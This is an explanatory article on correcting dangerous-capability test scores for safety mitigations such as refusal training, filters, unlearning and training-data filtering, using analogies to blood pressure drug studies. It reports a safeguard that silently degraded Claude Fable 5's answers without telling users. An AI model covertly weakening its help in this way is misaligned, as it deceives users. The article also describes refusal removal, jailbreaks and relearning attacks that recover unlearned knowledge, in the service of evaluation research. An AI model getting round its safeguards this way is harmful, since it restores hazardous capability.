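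Rewording a test to get fewer refusals changes the treated score. Suppose a model with an untreated score of 80% refuses half the questions in their original wording and a tenth of them in a more academic wording. Its treated score rises from 40% to 72%, and the mitigation effect falls from 40 points to 8, even though the model has not changed. A published mitigation effect is therefore hard to reuse unless the evaluator knows the questions' exact wording and how the test scored refusals.

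## Where can an estimate of the mitigation effect come from?

The simplest way to estimate a treatment's effect is to compare those who get it with those who don't. For blood pressure drugs, this comparison gives an answer with the wrong sign. In the UK Biobank sample that Yap and colleagues used, the median systolic pressure was 143 mmHg among people on medication and 135 among everyone else, so the drugs seem to raise pressure by 8. But if they lower it by 10, the treated group's median would have been 153 without them, which is 18 higher than the untreated group's:

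$$\underbrace{143-135}_{\text{observed gap: }8} \;=\; \underbrace{153-135}_{\text{gap without the drugs: }18} \;-\; \underbrace{10}_{\text{effect of the drugs}}$$

This is *confounding by indication*. Doctors prescribe the drugs because of high blood pressure, so the treated group had higher blood pressure to begin with. An analyst who mistook the observed gap for the drugs' effect would subtract 8 from every treated reading, bringing the treated median to 135. This subtraction would make the two groups' medians equal however strong the drugs were.

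Part of the 18 probably comes from age. The median pressure was 142.5 among people aged 60 to 73 and 128 among those under 50, and the older group was five times as likely to take the drugs. Comparing treated and untreated people of the same age would remove that part but not the rest, because doctors still choose to treat the people with the highest pressure within each age group.

### Comparing different models

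AI developers also decide which models get safety measures based on the capabilities those measures will hide. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, as having crossed its CB-1 threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, and therefore blocks requests for such help. It judged that the model fell short of the higher CB-2 threshold, but by so little that it added further filters on advanced biology to the version for the general public.

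SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026) describes a test of 542 prompts, written by hand by 15 specialists. A general-purpose model should refuse 398 of them, because they ask for dangerous knowledge or for research that someone could misuse, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers, the oldest model dating from 2022. The share of dangerous prompts that a model answered varied by more than 90 percentage points.

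The strongest safeguards were on a few highly capable models whose weights are private. Many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller, and no open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous prompts. A comparison of strict and permissive models therefore partly measures differences in capability.

Suppose that older models without safeguards score 40% on a biology test, and that a new model scores 60% with safeguards but would score 80% without them. The new model is 20 points ahead of the older ones, so safeguards appear to add 20 points when they remove 20. As with the blood pressure drugs, the difference that existed before treatment is larger than the treatment's effect and has the opposite sign.

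The bias can also go the other way, because the strictest models aren't always the most capable. Bowen and colleagues compared four models on hazardous chemistry. When asked for open-ended answers, GPT-4o complied with about 50% of dangerous requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with only 10–15%. But on multiple-choice questions, where refusals were too rare to lower any model's score noticeably, GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Claude about 55% and Gemini about 45%.

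Comparing GPT-4o with Claude and Gemini would suggest that strict safety training lowers scores on this test by 15 to 30 points, while comparing it with o1, which was just as strict, would suggest almost no effect. The comparison with o1 is closer to the truth here, but only because o1 and GPT-4o happened to have about the same knowledge of chemistry.

An analyst could try to adjust for general capability, for instance by comparing only models with similar scores on harmless science questions. This would help, but models with equal general scores can still differ in virology ability, and a developer that finds its model unusually good at virology has a reason to add stronger safeguards.

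### gpt-oss with and without its refusals

Comparing two versions of the same model avoids this problem. OpenAI made such a pair in August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, to find out what a determined attacker could turn the model into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

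The researchers first trained a copy of the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while it did about as well as before on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The steady GPQA score suggests that the extra training left the model's general ability intact. If the score had fallen by ten points, a low biology score could have meant either that the model knew little biology or that the extra training had damaged the model.

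The effect of removing refusals depended on the test. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on OpenAI's long biothreat questions because it refused to answer, so refusals had removed its entire score. This was the only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests on which the safety-trained model refused a substantial share of questions. The others use harmless questions about similar skills, such as finding the mistake in a lab protocol, so refusals could have lowered the model's scores only slightly.

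Wallace and colleagues then trained gpt-oss further on biology and on using a web browser. The model improved on many biology tests and exceeded the rough expert baseline of 20% on the long biothreat questions. But this version differs from the released one in at least three ways: it no longer refuses, has practised biology, and is better at searching the web. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its gains to the removal of refusals and to browsing.

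Suppose a released model scores 0%, a copy without refusals scores 30%, and a copy with further biology training scores 45%. The mitigation effect is 30 points. The other 15 come from skills the released model never had, so adding back 45 would overestimate its latent capability, meaning what it would have scored without safety training. The 45% score measures what an attacker could build from the weights, which is OpenAI's question.

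The original gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so any gain from further training had to come from something other than removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues found only a slight improvement on professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a longer attack, every version scored 0% without hints, so the test couldn't have revealed a difference between them.

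METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine. One of the six that METR considered urgent was to report refusal rates before and after the retraining, and to say which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. OpenAI added results for the version with only its refusals removed, and METR counted the recommendation as implemented. Those results separate the two causes for a test as a whole, but not for each failed answer.

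METR's review also led OpenAI to correct the scores. An earlier version of the test on lab protocols had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and ran every model again. But the review was narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out in 14 business days, and the transcripts it first shared came from a different model, o4-mini. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and removed one passage from its account at OpenAI's request, although it says its conclusions didn't change.

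### When no earlier untreated version exists

OpenAI had to retrain gpt-oss because it couldn't go back to a version from before the safety training. Such a version may not exist if a developer trains for safety and usefulness together. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes an extreme case where safety measures begin while the model is still learning language and facts from general text. The measures include rewriting unsafe text and mixing in examples of refusals. The experiments compare the effects of starting them at different points in a training run of 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

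If the safety measures begin at the start of training, every snapshot of the model is affected by them. If they begin after 60% of the run, the last untreated snapshot lacks the final 240 billion tokens of training. Comparing it with the finished model would mix the effect of the measures with the effect of that missing training. The snapshot would probably score too low, making the mitigation effect look too small. A second complete run without the measures would give a better comparison, but repeating the training of a leading model is very expensive.

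The usual alternative is to train the refusals out of the finished model, as OpenAI did, but this training can have other effects. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) retrained four small open-weight models on ordinary tasks such as school mathematics and reading comprehension, then gave them 1,840 unsafe questions. Models trained on tasks that required only a single letter or a "yes" or "no" often gave nonsensical one-letter or one-word answers to the unsafe questions.

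An automated grader, Llama Guard, marked many of these meaningless answers as harmful. An evaluator relying on it could have concluded that the model had stopped refusing, when it had actually stopped giving proper answers. In a capability test, the same mistake would lead the evaluator to record the model's poor result on biology questions as its score without safety training, and so to underestimate the mitigation effect.

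The choice of grader also affects the result when the answers make sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard, which checks for harmful content, with a grader that checks for compliance. The two didn't consistently give the same result for how retraining had changed a model. A model can comply with a request in a harmless way, so "no more refusals" can mean different things depending on the grader.

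Even retraining on harmless data can change how often a model refuses. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,000 ordinary requests and answers, which they had checked for safety-related material, in either English or one of eight translations. After training in Portuguese, one version of Google's Gemma 3 complied with four times as many harmful requests in that language as before. The smallest model, from the Qwen3 family, complied less often after training in most languages, perhaps because the training had damaged it. Changes in compliance were not consistently related to changes in general ability.

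These models had at most eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and the researchers used a low-compute retraining method that changes only a small part of the network. The stable score of gpt-oss on GPQA, a science test, suggests that a well-equipped developer can avoid most of the damage. But retraining could still have changed other things, such as how long the model's answers are or how well it uses tools.

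An evaluator could control for this side effect by training one copy of the model to stop refusing and giving another copy the same amount of training on harmless material, much as a drug trial gives its control group a placebo. Any damage from retraining in general should affect both copies. Harmless training can also change how often the model refuses, so the evaluator would still need to measure refusal rates in the original model and both copies.

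### One set of weights with and without filters

Filters are easier to study because a developer can switch them off without retraining the model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable has extra filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. For cybersecurity, a simple detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes suspicious cases to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block them.

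When a filter blocks a request in Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. The table shows how this affects scores. Anthropic doesn't report Fable's scores on the last two tests, which involve finding or exploiting software flaws. It says the filters trigger so consistently on such tests that Fable does almost exactly as well as Opus. The figures marked "about" rely on this claim.

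| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Mitigation effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 3.7 |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 83.8% | about 78% | 78.1% | about 6 |
| Firefox 147 (building working exploits) | 88.4% | about 9% | 8.8% | about 80 |

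The filters probably trigger about equally often on the two cybersecurity tests, but they lower Fable's score by roughly 6 points on one and 80 on the other. This is because Opus is nearly as good as Mythos at reproducing known flaws but rarely builds a working exploit. If the filters redirect every request to Opus, Fable's score equals Opus's, which is the lowest score it can have and contains no information about Mythos.

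This floor would rise if Opus improved, because Fable falls back to the most recent Opus model. Fable would then score higher on blocked tasks and the mitigation effect would shrink, even if Fable's own weights and filters stayed the same. The floor also depends on how a customer reaches the model, because Anthropic's API by default returns a refusal to a blocked request instead of an answer from Opus. An evaluator who counted those refusals as failures would find an effect of about 88 points on the Firefox test, compared with about 80 in the apps.

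Terminal-Bench is the intermediate case. The filters triggered in 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and Opus finished those attempts. If Opus had scored its usual 82.7% on them and Mythos its usual 88.0%, the filters would have lowered Fable's score by only about 1.1 points. The actual drop of 3.7 points implies an average score of about 70% on the redirected attempts, assuming they were otherwise typical.

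The filters may have triggered on tasks that are unusually hard for Opus, or Opus may have done worse because it had to continue work another model had started. The difference in scores could also be due to chance. Each model made 445 attempts, so the difference has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

Opus doesn't always take over at the start. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Fable, the stronger model, may have made some progress by then, so it could do slightly better than Opus on a test like this. Anthropic's conclusion that the two perform almost identically is still reasonable, since each attempt could run for up to 300 turns.

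The comparison between Fable and Mythos measures only the effect of the filters. Mythos still has its refusal training, so Anthropic ran the biology tests most prone to refusals on a separate helpful-only version. Anthropic expected that version and the final Mythos 5 to have similar dangerous abilities, but didn't compare their performance directly. The published scores therefore don't show how much the refusal training lowers performance.

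Even the helpful-only version was sometimes reluctant to help. Anthropic used another model to check 2,440 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version, and researchers read the nine that looked suspicious. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but did the task anyway. In two others, its reasoning showed that it intended not to try too hard to evade DNA screening. Anthropic couldn't tell whether this made the answers worse. With so few cases, the effect on the overall score was probably small.

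### A safeguard that users couldn't see

To correct a score for the effect of a safety measure, an evaluator has to know whether the measure was active. For two days in June 2026, users of Fable 5 couldn't always know this. Besides the visible filters, Anthropic had added a safeguard against using Fable to develop competing AI models, out of concern about speeding up developers with weaker safety measures. According to the original description, reproduced in the 2026 essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

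Fable would still answer, without falling back to Opus, but the answer would be less effective. Anthropic said it could do this by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or adding a small set of specially trained weights. Fortune (2026) explained that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an ordinary user would rarely trigger it, but an AI research test made up of tasks on training large language models could trigger it in most of its runs.

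Suppose an evaluator runs Fable on 100 such tasks and it scores 60%. If the safeguard was active in none of the runs, the untreated score is also 60%. If it was active in half of them and lowered the model's chance of success by 30 percentage points in those runs, the untreated score is 75%. The evaluator can't tell which of these is true, and counting refusals won't help because there aren't any. Anthropic says early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which an outsider could easily have mistaken for a lack of ability.

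One argument for secrecy, the essay points out, is that attackers often improve a jailbreak by trying many versions and keeping the ones that get past the filter. A visible block helps them do this, while a slightly worse answer is much harder to learn from. But secrecy also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes. After Anthropic made the safeguard visible, one reader of the essay described being moved to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader wouldn't have detected the change without the notice.

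Critics objected to the safeguard at once. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupted its answers to serve its maker's goals. On June 11, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with one that passes the request to Opus and tells the user. The new version is much better for an evaluator, even if it lowers the score more, because the evaluator can count the affected runs and analyse them separately.

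### From earlier models to the next one

A pair of versions shows the mitigation effect for one model, so an outsider who wants to correct another model's score has to assume that the effect carries over. Suppose a developer has published scores for such pairs from three earlier models on the same test, and safety training lowered their scores by 5, 10 and 21 points. The obvious correction is to add the average, 12 points, to the next model's score.

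The uncertainty is much larger than the correction. The three losses have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If the next model comes from the same population of models, and the losses in that population follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for its loss is

$$12 \pm 4.30 \times 8.2 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{3}} \;\approx\; 12 \pm 41.$$

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three values give only a rough estimate of how much models vary. The square root accounts for both the next model's difference from the average and the uncertainty in the average itself.

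If the next model scores 45% with safety training, the corrected score is 57%, with an interval from 16% to 98%. Assuming that safety training can't raise a score would lift the lower end to 45%, but that is just the observed score, and the interval would still cover nearly every score above it.

If the standard deviation stayed the same, ten pairs would narrow the interval to about ±19 points. An unlimited number would narrow it only to about ±16, because the models would still differ from one another.

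The assumption that the next model resembles the earlier ones may also be wrong. In this example the losses grow, and their average of 12 points is well below the latest loss of 21. Suppose the three models would have scored 20%, 40% and 84% without safety training. Each then lost a quarter of its score, as it would if it refused a quarter of the questions and got no credit for them. If the next model scores 66% with safety training, dividing by 0.75 gives 88%, while adding the average loss of 12 points gives 78%.

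So a percentage might carry over between models when a fixed number of points doesn't. This works only if refusal rates are stable, and they can change even within one model. In the three months when SecureBio was finishing BioTIER, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, because Google had added filters to the service customers use to access the model. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. An effect measured for one model might therefore not apply a few months later, even if the model's name is the same.

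The effect of a blood pressure drug is easier to estimate because a given dose is the same product in every trial. The class-specific constants that Yap and colleagues used came from hundreds of trials. Safety training, however, differs between developers, and each developer revises it from one model to the next. Companies also typically keep the untreated versions private for safety reasons, as Bowen and colleagues note, so outsiders can't produce more pairs of treated and untreated models.

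The most useful pair would come from the same developer and the same test, using a model with similar ability and safety training. Even then, an evaluator couldn't tell from one pair how much the effect varies. They could use it to judge whether the safeguards are likely to hide 5 points or 50, but not whether a model is just above or just below a threshold.

### Several mitigations at once

Most released models have more than one safeguard, and adding up their separate effects gives the wrong total. Suppose a model would score 80% on open questions without safeguards. Refusal training alone makes it refuse half the questions, and a filter alone blocks 60% of them. The questions are equally difficult, and any question that either safeguard stops scores zero. The separate effects are then drops of 40 and 48 percentage points, which add up to 88, more than the model's entire score without safeguards.

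| Version | Questions answered | Score | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 100% | 80% | 0 |
| Refusal training only | 50% | 40% | 40 |
| Filter only | 40% | 32% | 48 |
| Both, where the filter also blocks everything the model refuses | 40% | 32% | 48 |
| Both, acting independently | 20% | 16% | 64 |
| Both, with as little overlap as possible | 0% | 0% | 80 |

The separate losses add up to 88 points, more than the model scored without safeguards, because the sum double-counts every question that both safeguards stop. Adding 88 points back would give 120%, 104% or 88%, depending on how much the safeguards overlap, and all three are too high.

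If the two safeguards act independently, their effects should be multiplied rather than added. The model then answers 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the questions, and dividing its score of 16% by 0.2 gives the correct 80%. But the safeguards probably aren't independent, because both target the most dangerous questions. If they overlapped completely, the model would score 32%, and the same calculation would give 160%.

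Overlap also makes a safeguard's measured effect depend on which other safeguards are in place. In the table, the filter alone lowers the score by 48 points. Added to a model that already refuses half the questions, it lowers the score by only 8 points if the overlap is complete, a sixth as much. Blood pressure drugs overlap far less. In the trials that Wu and colleagues reviewed, adding a second drug lowered systolic pressure 84% as much as that drug did alone.

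This affects how to read published pairs. The gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is the effect of filters on a model that already had refusal training, so an evaluator can't add it to a refusal effect from some other model. Wallace and colleagues made a helpful-only gpt-oss by removing its refusals, but OpenAI had also filtered the model's training data, and any effect of that filtering remained.

To recover the untreated score, a developer needs only one comparison, between the model with all its safeguards and the same model with none. Testing versions with only some of the safeguards shows how much protection remains if one fails. Measuring every combination quickly becomes impractical, since two safeguards have four combinations and five have 32.

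## What if the mitigation removes an ability instead of hiding it?

Suppose two models each score 30% on a biology test, and versions of them without safety measures both score 60%. The first model was trained to refuse, so the knowledge behind the missing 30 points is still in its weights. The second model's developer removed hazardous documents from the training text, so the model never learned the answers. Adding back 30 points gives 60% for both. The first model could score this today if someone got past its refusals, but for the second, 60% is the score of a different model whose training text included the hazardous documents.

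Blood pressure medication is closer to removing an ability than to hiding one, because the drug actually lowers the pressure. If a patient on the drug has a reading of 143, an estimate of 153 is what the pressure would have been without the drug, not a pressure the patient still has. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can usually get the higher pressure back by stopping the pills, while a model can't recall a document it never read.

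The right capability estimate depends on who might misuse the model. Hidden knowledge matters because a thief can recover it by retraining the stolen weights, and any user who finds a jailbreak can reach it too. An ability the model never had matters mainly to the developer, who has to decide whether filtering the training data is worthwhile and how closely to guard an unfiltered version.

### Unlearning on the WMDP benchmark

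Unlearning is harder to classify than refusal training or data filtering, because the model once had the knowledge and may still have it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ran the first large test of unlearning for hazardous knowledge. They published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous work or is part of it, but leave out the most sensitive details. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses would score about 25%.

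They also introduced an unlearning method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). As a model reads text, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses as input. RMU retrains the model so that hazardous text produces large activations in a random direction, which the later layers can't use. At the same time, it keeps the activations for ordinary text close to what they were. Training minimises

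$$\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{hazardous}) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{ordinary}) - h_{\text{old}}(\text{ordinary})\rVert^2,$$

averaged over the words in each kind of text. Here $h$ stands for the activations at one layer, $\mathbf{u}$ is the random direction, $c$ sets how large the activations become, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the training gives to preserving everything else.

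| Model | Biology, before and after | Cybersecurity, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The hazardous scores fell nearly to chance, while general knowledge scores hardly changed. However, scores on the most closely related harmless subjects, introductory virology and computer security, fell sharply. The results are also a clear example of a floor. Yi-34B scored much higher than Zephyr-7B on biology before unlearning, but afterwards their scores were within a point of each other. Adding Zephyr's loss of 32.5 points to Yi's score of 30.7% gives 63.2%, which is about Zephyr's original score and 12 points below Yi's original score.

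Li and colleagues found some signs that the knowledge was gone. They trained linear probes, simple statistical models that predict the right answer from a network's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also used an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt. The attack made the original Yi-34B answer in fewer than 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But they tried it on only one question from each of the two subjects.

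Other evidence suggested that the knowledge was still there. RMU had changed only three layers, and Li and colleagues wrote that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they retrained an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score recovered. They had designed RMU for closed models, where the developer can apply it just before release and users never get the weights. The score after unlearning is a close estimate of what those users can get from the model, and adding back the drop would exaggerate it. But someone who stole the weights could retrain the model, and the recovery suggests that the original score is a better estimate of what they could get.

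### Testing for hidden facts by retraining on others

A recovered score is ambiguous, because retraining could either uncover old knowledge or teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, distinguish the two by using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After unlearning all of the facts, they retrain the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. If the model gets those right, it must have kept them, because the retraining could not have taught them.

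Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. An unlearning method has removed that fact only if the final weights would be no different, apart from chance, had the year been 1949. Formally, if $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the answer to the question, the mutual information between the last two must be zero:

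$$I\big(U(\theta),\,Y\big) = 0.$$

Deeb and Roger mainly used the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and running the usual training in reverse on the unwanted facts. They calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's score on the test facts after retraining by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts that the model had learned in its main training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that left its other knowledge mostly intact.

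The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes points from guessing. If the original model scores 60% after retraining, a model that knows nothing and scores 25% by guessing has a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% then means a score of about 53%, so retraining still restores roughly four fifths of the 35 points that come from knowledge.

As a check, they retrained a model on randomly generated birthdays that it had never seen. Its score on the other birthdays reached 31.2% at most, so retraining by itself taught the model very little about the test facts. They also taught a model such birthdays in a short extra round of training, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35%, so the test doesn't always find hidden knowledge. This result also suggests that testing unlearning on recently taught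 facts will give results that are too optimistic.

A high recovery rate is strong evidence that a method hid the facts, but a low one is weaker evidence that it removed them. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some wouldn't recover the others. The test also works only for facts, because a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces. Dangerous work in a laboratory or on a computer network takes skills as well as facts.

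### Results from 2026

Later experiments mostly support the view that standard unlearning hides knowledge rather than removing it. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), for example, retraining on text from one of WMDP's two unlearned subjects brought back knowledge of the other. A model can't learn virology from text about software flaws, so the biology knowledge must still have been in the weights.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested Zephyr-7B after unlearning with NPO, a method that trains the model to treat hazardous text as a bad response. The unlearned model scored 26% on WMDP biology. After retraining on 60 samples, it scored 63%, almost the same as the 63.7% Li and colleagues had measured for the original Zephyr. Sixty samples could hardly have taught it the answers to a test of more than a thousand questions. With an added procedure that makes relearning harder,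 the model scored only 36% after the same retraining.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why the knowledge comes back so easily. A model's activations vary mostly along a few main directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along those directions, and retraining on a sample of the facts often reverses more than 90% of that change. In their approximate theory, the share of the change along one direction that retraining reverses is

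$$1 - e^{-k\sigma^2 T},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is how much the activations vary along the direction, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $k$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to restore. Xiao and colleagues developed a method that concentrates unlearning on these minor directions, and tested it on Llama 3.1 with Deeb and Roger's procedure.

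| Subject and method | Original score | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of the drop that came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 90% |
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 62% |
| Cybersecurity, most resistant combination of methods | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 18% |

The two cybersecurity models look almost the same before retraining, with drops of 28.9 and 31.7 points. Adding back either drop gives 57.6%, which is only 3 points more than a thief could get from the RMU model with this retraining, but 26 points more than the 31.6% a thief could get from the other model. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the size of the drop how much of the knowledge a thief could recover. The 31.6% is a minimum, because a thief could retrain for longer or in a different way.

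Changes inside the network don't settle whether an ability was removed or hidden either. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on four models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They measured how much each method changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to its weights for hazardous text, harmless text on related subjects and general text. Methods with similar scores for forgetting could leave very different changes inside the model. On Llama 3.1, RMU changed this sensitivity by about 7% for hazardous text and 6% for related harmless text, but by only 0.2% for general text. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that even a large change doesn't prove the knowledge is gone.

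### Filtering the training data

A model that never reads about a subject should have no knowledge of it for a mitigation to hide. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on either filtered or unfiltered data. Their filter searches for 6,178 terms typical of hazardous biology. The strong version discards every document that contains at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version sends some of these documents to a classifier, which can approve them. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total needed for training.

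This design gives an unusually good untreated comparison. The filtered and unfiltered models have the same architecture and trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. (To make up for the missing documents, the filtered models read some of the others more than once.)

O'Brien and colleagues first adapted WMDP's biology questions, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer. One adapted test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On this test, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. The other test presents each answer separately and counts the one the model assigns the highest probability as its choice. On this test, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the filtered one 24.4%, which is no better than guessing. The filtered model's average on general tests was only half a point lower.

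The mitigation effect is 7.6 points on the first test and 11.9 on the second. Adding it back gives the unfiltered model's score exactly, but none of those points reflect an ability the filtered model is hiding. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, for up to 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it. Safeguards added after training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text.

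So the corrected score is too high an estimate of the capability a thief would get by only uncovering what is in the weights. It would still help a developer who wanted to know how much protection the filter gives, or how dangerous the next model might be without it.

A user may be able to supply the knowledge that filtering removed. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with the help of another AI model and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer. The models did well, because filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and use them. If the information is online, a user might therefore get much more from a model with web search than its score without search suggests. Adding back the effect of filtering wouldn't estimate this gain, because the gain depends on what the search finds. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that the user could run the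 same search without the model. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the passages, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the passages.

### Filtered data that the model could do without

Filtering training data doesn't always remove an ability. Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA instead of ordinary text, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Researchers from Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, and from several universities and safety groups tested the seven-billion-parameter version using a framework called BioRiskEval. They trained it further on a small set of related viruses. After 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on a single chip, it could model the kind of virus that the developers had excluded.

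They also used linear probes to predict dangerous traits of viruses from the model's activations, without retraining the model. The predictions were about as good as those from models with no filtering. For those traits, testing the model's direct output would have shown a loss of ability that was at least partly an illusion.

The Evo 2 results probably differ from O'Brien and colleagues' because related viruses share much of their genetic structure, so Evo 2 could learn general patterns from the viruses left in its training data. By contrast, the answer to a question about one specific experiment may appear in only a few papers, and a model can't work it out from the rest of biology. The two studies used such different models and tests that comparing 50 steps with 10,000 gives only a rough idea of the gap.

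For Evo 2, adding back the drop in its output would give a reasonable estimate of what anyone could restore in an afternoon, since the weights are public. But the ability is weak. The correlation between predicted and actual effects of mutations was only about 0.2, so the predictions account for roughly 4% of the variation. Scale AI considers them far too unreliable for malicious use.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss, a safety measure applied to the training data had no visible effect on the model's ability in biology. Besides filtering out hazardous text, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had not had this reduction but was about as good at general science and mathematics. They trained both models in the same way not to refuse, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

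The estimated effect is therefore close to zero, and there is nothing to add back for a thief, a user or the developer. This isn't very surprising, since halving a dataset still leaves many documents that repeat the same facts. The comparison is weaker than O'Brien and colleagues' because gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, and their scores could differ by a few points for other reasons. If o4-mini's training text had gone through a similar filter for hazardous material, the comparison would not measure the filter's effect. Wallace and colleagues suggest, reassuringly, that an attacker may not gain much by simply training gpt-oss on more biology text.

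Filtering can make a model look more dangerous on some tests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that models trained only on safe text were the most likely to continue a harmful prompt when tested straight after their main training. That test measures willingness more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies that take no special knowledge, such as producing toxic text. The same kind of filter can therefore have a positive mitigation effect on a test of facts and a negative one on a test of behaviour.

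### Does hard-to-recover knowledge count as latent capability?

Knowledge that returns after 60 samples clearly counts as latent, but it is less clear whether knowledge that takes months of work to recover does too. One view is that an evaluator should count everything a capable attacker could get from the weights. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect dangerous data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They count the knowledge whether the model already had it or learned it from the attacker. This standard makes sense for publishing weights, because the developer can't take them back if someone finds a better attack.

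The other view is that safety may only require knowledge to be hard enough to reach. Deeb and Roger accept in principle that safety doesn't strictly need full removal. Safety then depends on how hard an attack is to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which is cheap, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000. They think the main obstacle would be getting good data, since even the fairly harmless WMDP material was expensive to make. Wallace and colleagues likewise note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice probably has. An attacker who could produce such data would also need the model less.

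Researchers tend to overestimate how hard it is to recover a hidden ability. Nobody can try every jailbreak, and people have jailbroken RMU models by hand after many automated attacks failed. Deeb and Roger therefore prefer removal as a goal, even if it is stricter than necessary.

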